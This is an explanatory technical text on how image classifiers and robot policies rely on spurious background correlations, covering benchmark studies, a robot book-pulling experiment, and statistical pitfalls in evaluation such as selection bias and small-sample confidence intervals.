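### Backgrounds that are less and less related to the object

ImageNet-9 has only matching and non-matching backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested backgrounds between these two extremes. To make the backgrounds, they removed the object from 1,137 photographs, filled the hole with a generative model and checked the results by eye. They then pasted cutouts from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds and tested 35 networks on the resulting set of about 954,000 pictures.

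To decide how unrelated an object and a background are, they used the fact that a classifier stores a list of weights for each class. Similar classes have lists that point in similar directions, so the distance between classes i and j is

distance = 1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where w is the list of weights. They averaged this over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. For each background, they then ranked the classes by distance from the class of the object that had originally been there.

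Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew for all 35 networks. It was 9 to 19 points lower on the farthest 25 classes than on the nearest 25, with an average drop of 14.5 points. Six representative networks also recognized 13.3% of the photographs from the background alone, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

Some of the 14.5-point loss is unrelated to the background, because some cutouts are harder to recognize and these aren't spread evenly over the distances. When Bersch and colleagues controlled for the size and position of each object and the difficulty of each cutout and background, the loss shrank to 9.9 points. Also controlling for the sharpness of the pasted edges, on a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, made almost no difference.

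The steady decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. Accuracy fell with distance on 184 of them and rose on the other 76. Natural scenes such as sea or forest mostly made distant objects harder to recognize, while rooms, roads and other human surroundings more often made them easier. Bersch and colleagues don't know why. The decline also depends on how one defines distance. When they ranked the classes by the similarity of their names or by their place in a dictionary's hierarchy, accuracy fell at first and then rose again for most networks.

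These results are the best current evidence that image networks still depend on backgrounds, but the networks tested are older than the study. They are publicly available classifiers, the newest from about 2023, and one version of CLIP. Developers still build on such networks, so the finding matters in practice, but it doesn't show how the largest models of 2026 behave. The losses can't be compared directly with the ImageNet-9 gaps, because choosing among 1,000 classes is much harder than choosing among nine.

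A vision transformer, a common type of image network, divides a picture into small patches and combines what it finds in them. In some of the errors, many patches pointed to the right class but the final answer was wrong. The right class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that switched to the second choice when the patches pointing to it formed a compact cluster raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Bersch and colleagues chose the rule's settings on the same pictures, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The network often contained the information about the object even when its answer was wrong, so retraining on varied backgrounds may not be the only remedy.

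### When a network should use the background

Backgrounds often carry useful information, which a network loses if it ignores them completely. *Context in object detection* (2025) notes that people use the surroundings to identify a partly hidden object, and Xiao and colleagues accept that a network may need the background when the object is blurry.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, tested how much models rely on backgrounds by cropping pictures tightly around the object. Cropping lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, a large model that matches pictures with text, from 82.1% to 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy fell 17 points on a set with especially strong links between objects and backgrounds, but mainly because the program that found the objects often cropped the wrong region. On pictures of fungi, whose species grow in particular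 surroundings, the accuracy of a model specialized in biology fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that earlier networks got wrong, cropping raised the accuracy of a standard network from 10.4% to 30.0%.

The example with two cues shows how much weight the background deserves. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the shape cue, and let q be the share of images in which the background agrees with the label. The most accurate classifier adds up the evidence as

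score for "cow" = 2s/σ² + b · ln(q/(1 − q))

and answers "cow" if the total is positive. With σ² = 1 and q = 95%, this is 2s + 2.9b, so the background decides the answer whenever s is between −1.5 and 1.5. If the shape is clearer, with σ² = 1/4, the score is 8s + 2.9b, and the background decides only when s is between −0.4 and 0.4. When q is 50%, the background gets no weight at all.

The q in this formula has to be the value where the network will be used. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training images but only 60% of the images in use, the right weight on b is 0.4, and a network that learned 2.9 gives the background about seven times the right weight. A developer can estimate q by labeling a modest number of pictures from where the network will be used. It's reasonable to keep a link that has a stable cause, as with fungi and their habitat, but the developer should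 remove one that comes from how someone collected the pictures.

Janouskova and colleagues also ran the classifier on both the crop and the whole picture and kept the more confident answer, after weighting it by how clearly the crop showed an object. With the standard network, this scored 25.6% on ImageNet-A and 83.4% on ImageNet, where whole pictures alone scored 82.4%. The combination is less reliable when backgrounds are misleading. On Spawrious, the set of dogs with swapped surroundings, a network trained on whole pictures scored 37.9% and one trained on crops scored 94.3%, but the two combined scored 83.0%.

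### A robot that pulled the wrong way

In robotics, a spurious correlation can lead to the wrong movement. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take a particular book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, the arm can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the arm has to pull it vertically, or the upper book falls. Agia (2026) includes the same experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a wider study of why robot policies fail in use.

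The 120 demonstrations contained 60 of each movement, so the data looked balanced. But the background gave the movement away:

| Demonstrations | Background | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with the book alone | white | horizontal |
| 20 with a book on top | white | vertical |
| 40 with a book on top | dark | vertical |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in 44% of its 25 trials.

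To find the demonstrations responsible, Agia and colleagues ran the policy, marked each trial +1 for success or −1 for failure, and estimated how strongly each demonstration had pushed the policy toward the actions it took. A demonstration's score is the average over the trials of

(+1 or −1) × (its influence on the actions in that trial)

A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged the actions in failed trials. Horizontal pulls in front of a white background scored lowest. After Agia and colleagues rebalanced the demonstrations using these scores and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84% of the trials.

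An older method, which trains a classifier to tell failed trials from successful ones, identified the wrong feature as the cause of failure. The policy fails when there is a book on top, so the classifier learns a spurious correlation between the book and failure. Removing demonstrations with a book on top would then make the policy's spurious correlation worse.

The improvement from 11 to 21 successes out of 25 is unlikely to be chance. But every test used the white background, so although rebalancing fixed the failure, the policy may still rely on the background. The paired test would be easy to run here by leaving the books exactly where they are, hanging a dark sheet behind the shelf, and checking whether the arm moves differently.

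### Errors in the test itself

A developer who tries many versions of a network and keeps the one that does best on the real test images will overestimate its accuracy. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on a different set of 100 images. The best of them will score about 87% or 88% by luck. When all versions are tested on the same images, the effect is usually smaller but doesn't disappear. To avoid it, the developer can choose a version using one set of real images, then test it once on another set. The second set should preferably come from a different day or place, since neighboring frames of a video are almost identical.

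Cutting an object out and pasting it onto a new background also introduces artifacts. In ImageNet-9, the first network in the table lost 32 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but it had already lost 12 of those points on the same-class backgrounds. Without that control, a reader would attribute all 32 points to the background. A test that edits images therefore needs a control that makes the same edit but leaves the feature's meaning unchanged.

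Masks can also miss part of the object. Sehwag and colleagues found ImageNet pictures in which people had marked only some of the ants, so the supposed background still contained ants. They therefore compared networks with one another on the same pictures, so that every network faced the same labeling errors.

**Small samples.** Robot tests often have only 10 to 50 trials. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that it contains the true success rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, whose ends are

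( p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Tobin and colleagues' robot succeeded in 38 of 40 grasp attempts, which is compatible with true success rates of roughly 83% to 99%. The table shows the formula's results for the same observed rate of 95% at other sample sizes.

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| 38 of 40 | 83% to 99% |
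| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| 380 of 400 | 92% to 97% |

Even with ten successes in ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as 72%. Above about 100 trials, halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many trials.

The interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that conditions stay the same. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, which gives an interval of 43% to 82% for its true success rate. After someone reorganized the laboratory, the policy failed in all 8 trials from the same starting positions. Some change in the room had affected the policy, and the researchers noticed only because they had kept the starting positions fixed.

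One recommended procedure is to write down what counts as success before the test, match the starting positions using an overlay of an earlier camera image, and alternate between policies within one session so that the person judging doesn't know which one is running. Matching the starting positions also makes a robot experiment a paired test.

Training adds uncertainty too. Janouskova and colleagues found that saved versions of a network trained on Spawrious performed very differently on the new backgrounds, but the validation images from the training set were too easy to reveal the differences. Testing one trained network therefore gives only weak evidence of how another will perform.

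### Checklist

- Change one feature at a time and compare the predictions on matched pairs.
- Include values outside the training range.
- Apply the same edit to a control version that keeps the feature's link to the answer.
- Report accuracy next to the gap, for the worst backgrounds as well as on average.
- Check on pictures from the place of use whether the feature predicts the answer there.
- Keep one set of real images for a single final test.
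- Give the number of trials and a confidence interval, and repeat the test on several training runs.
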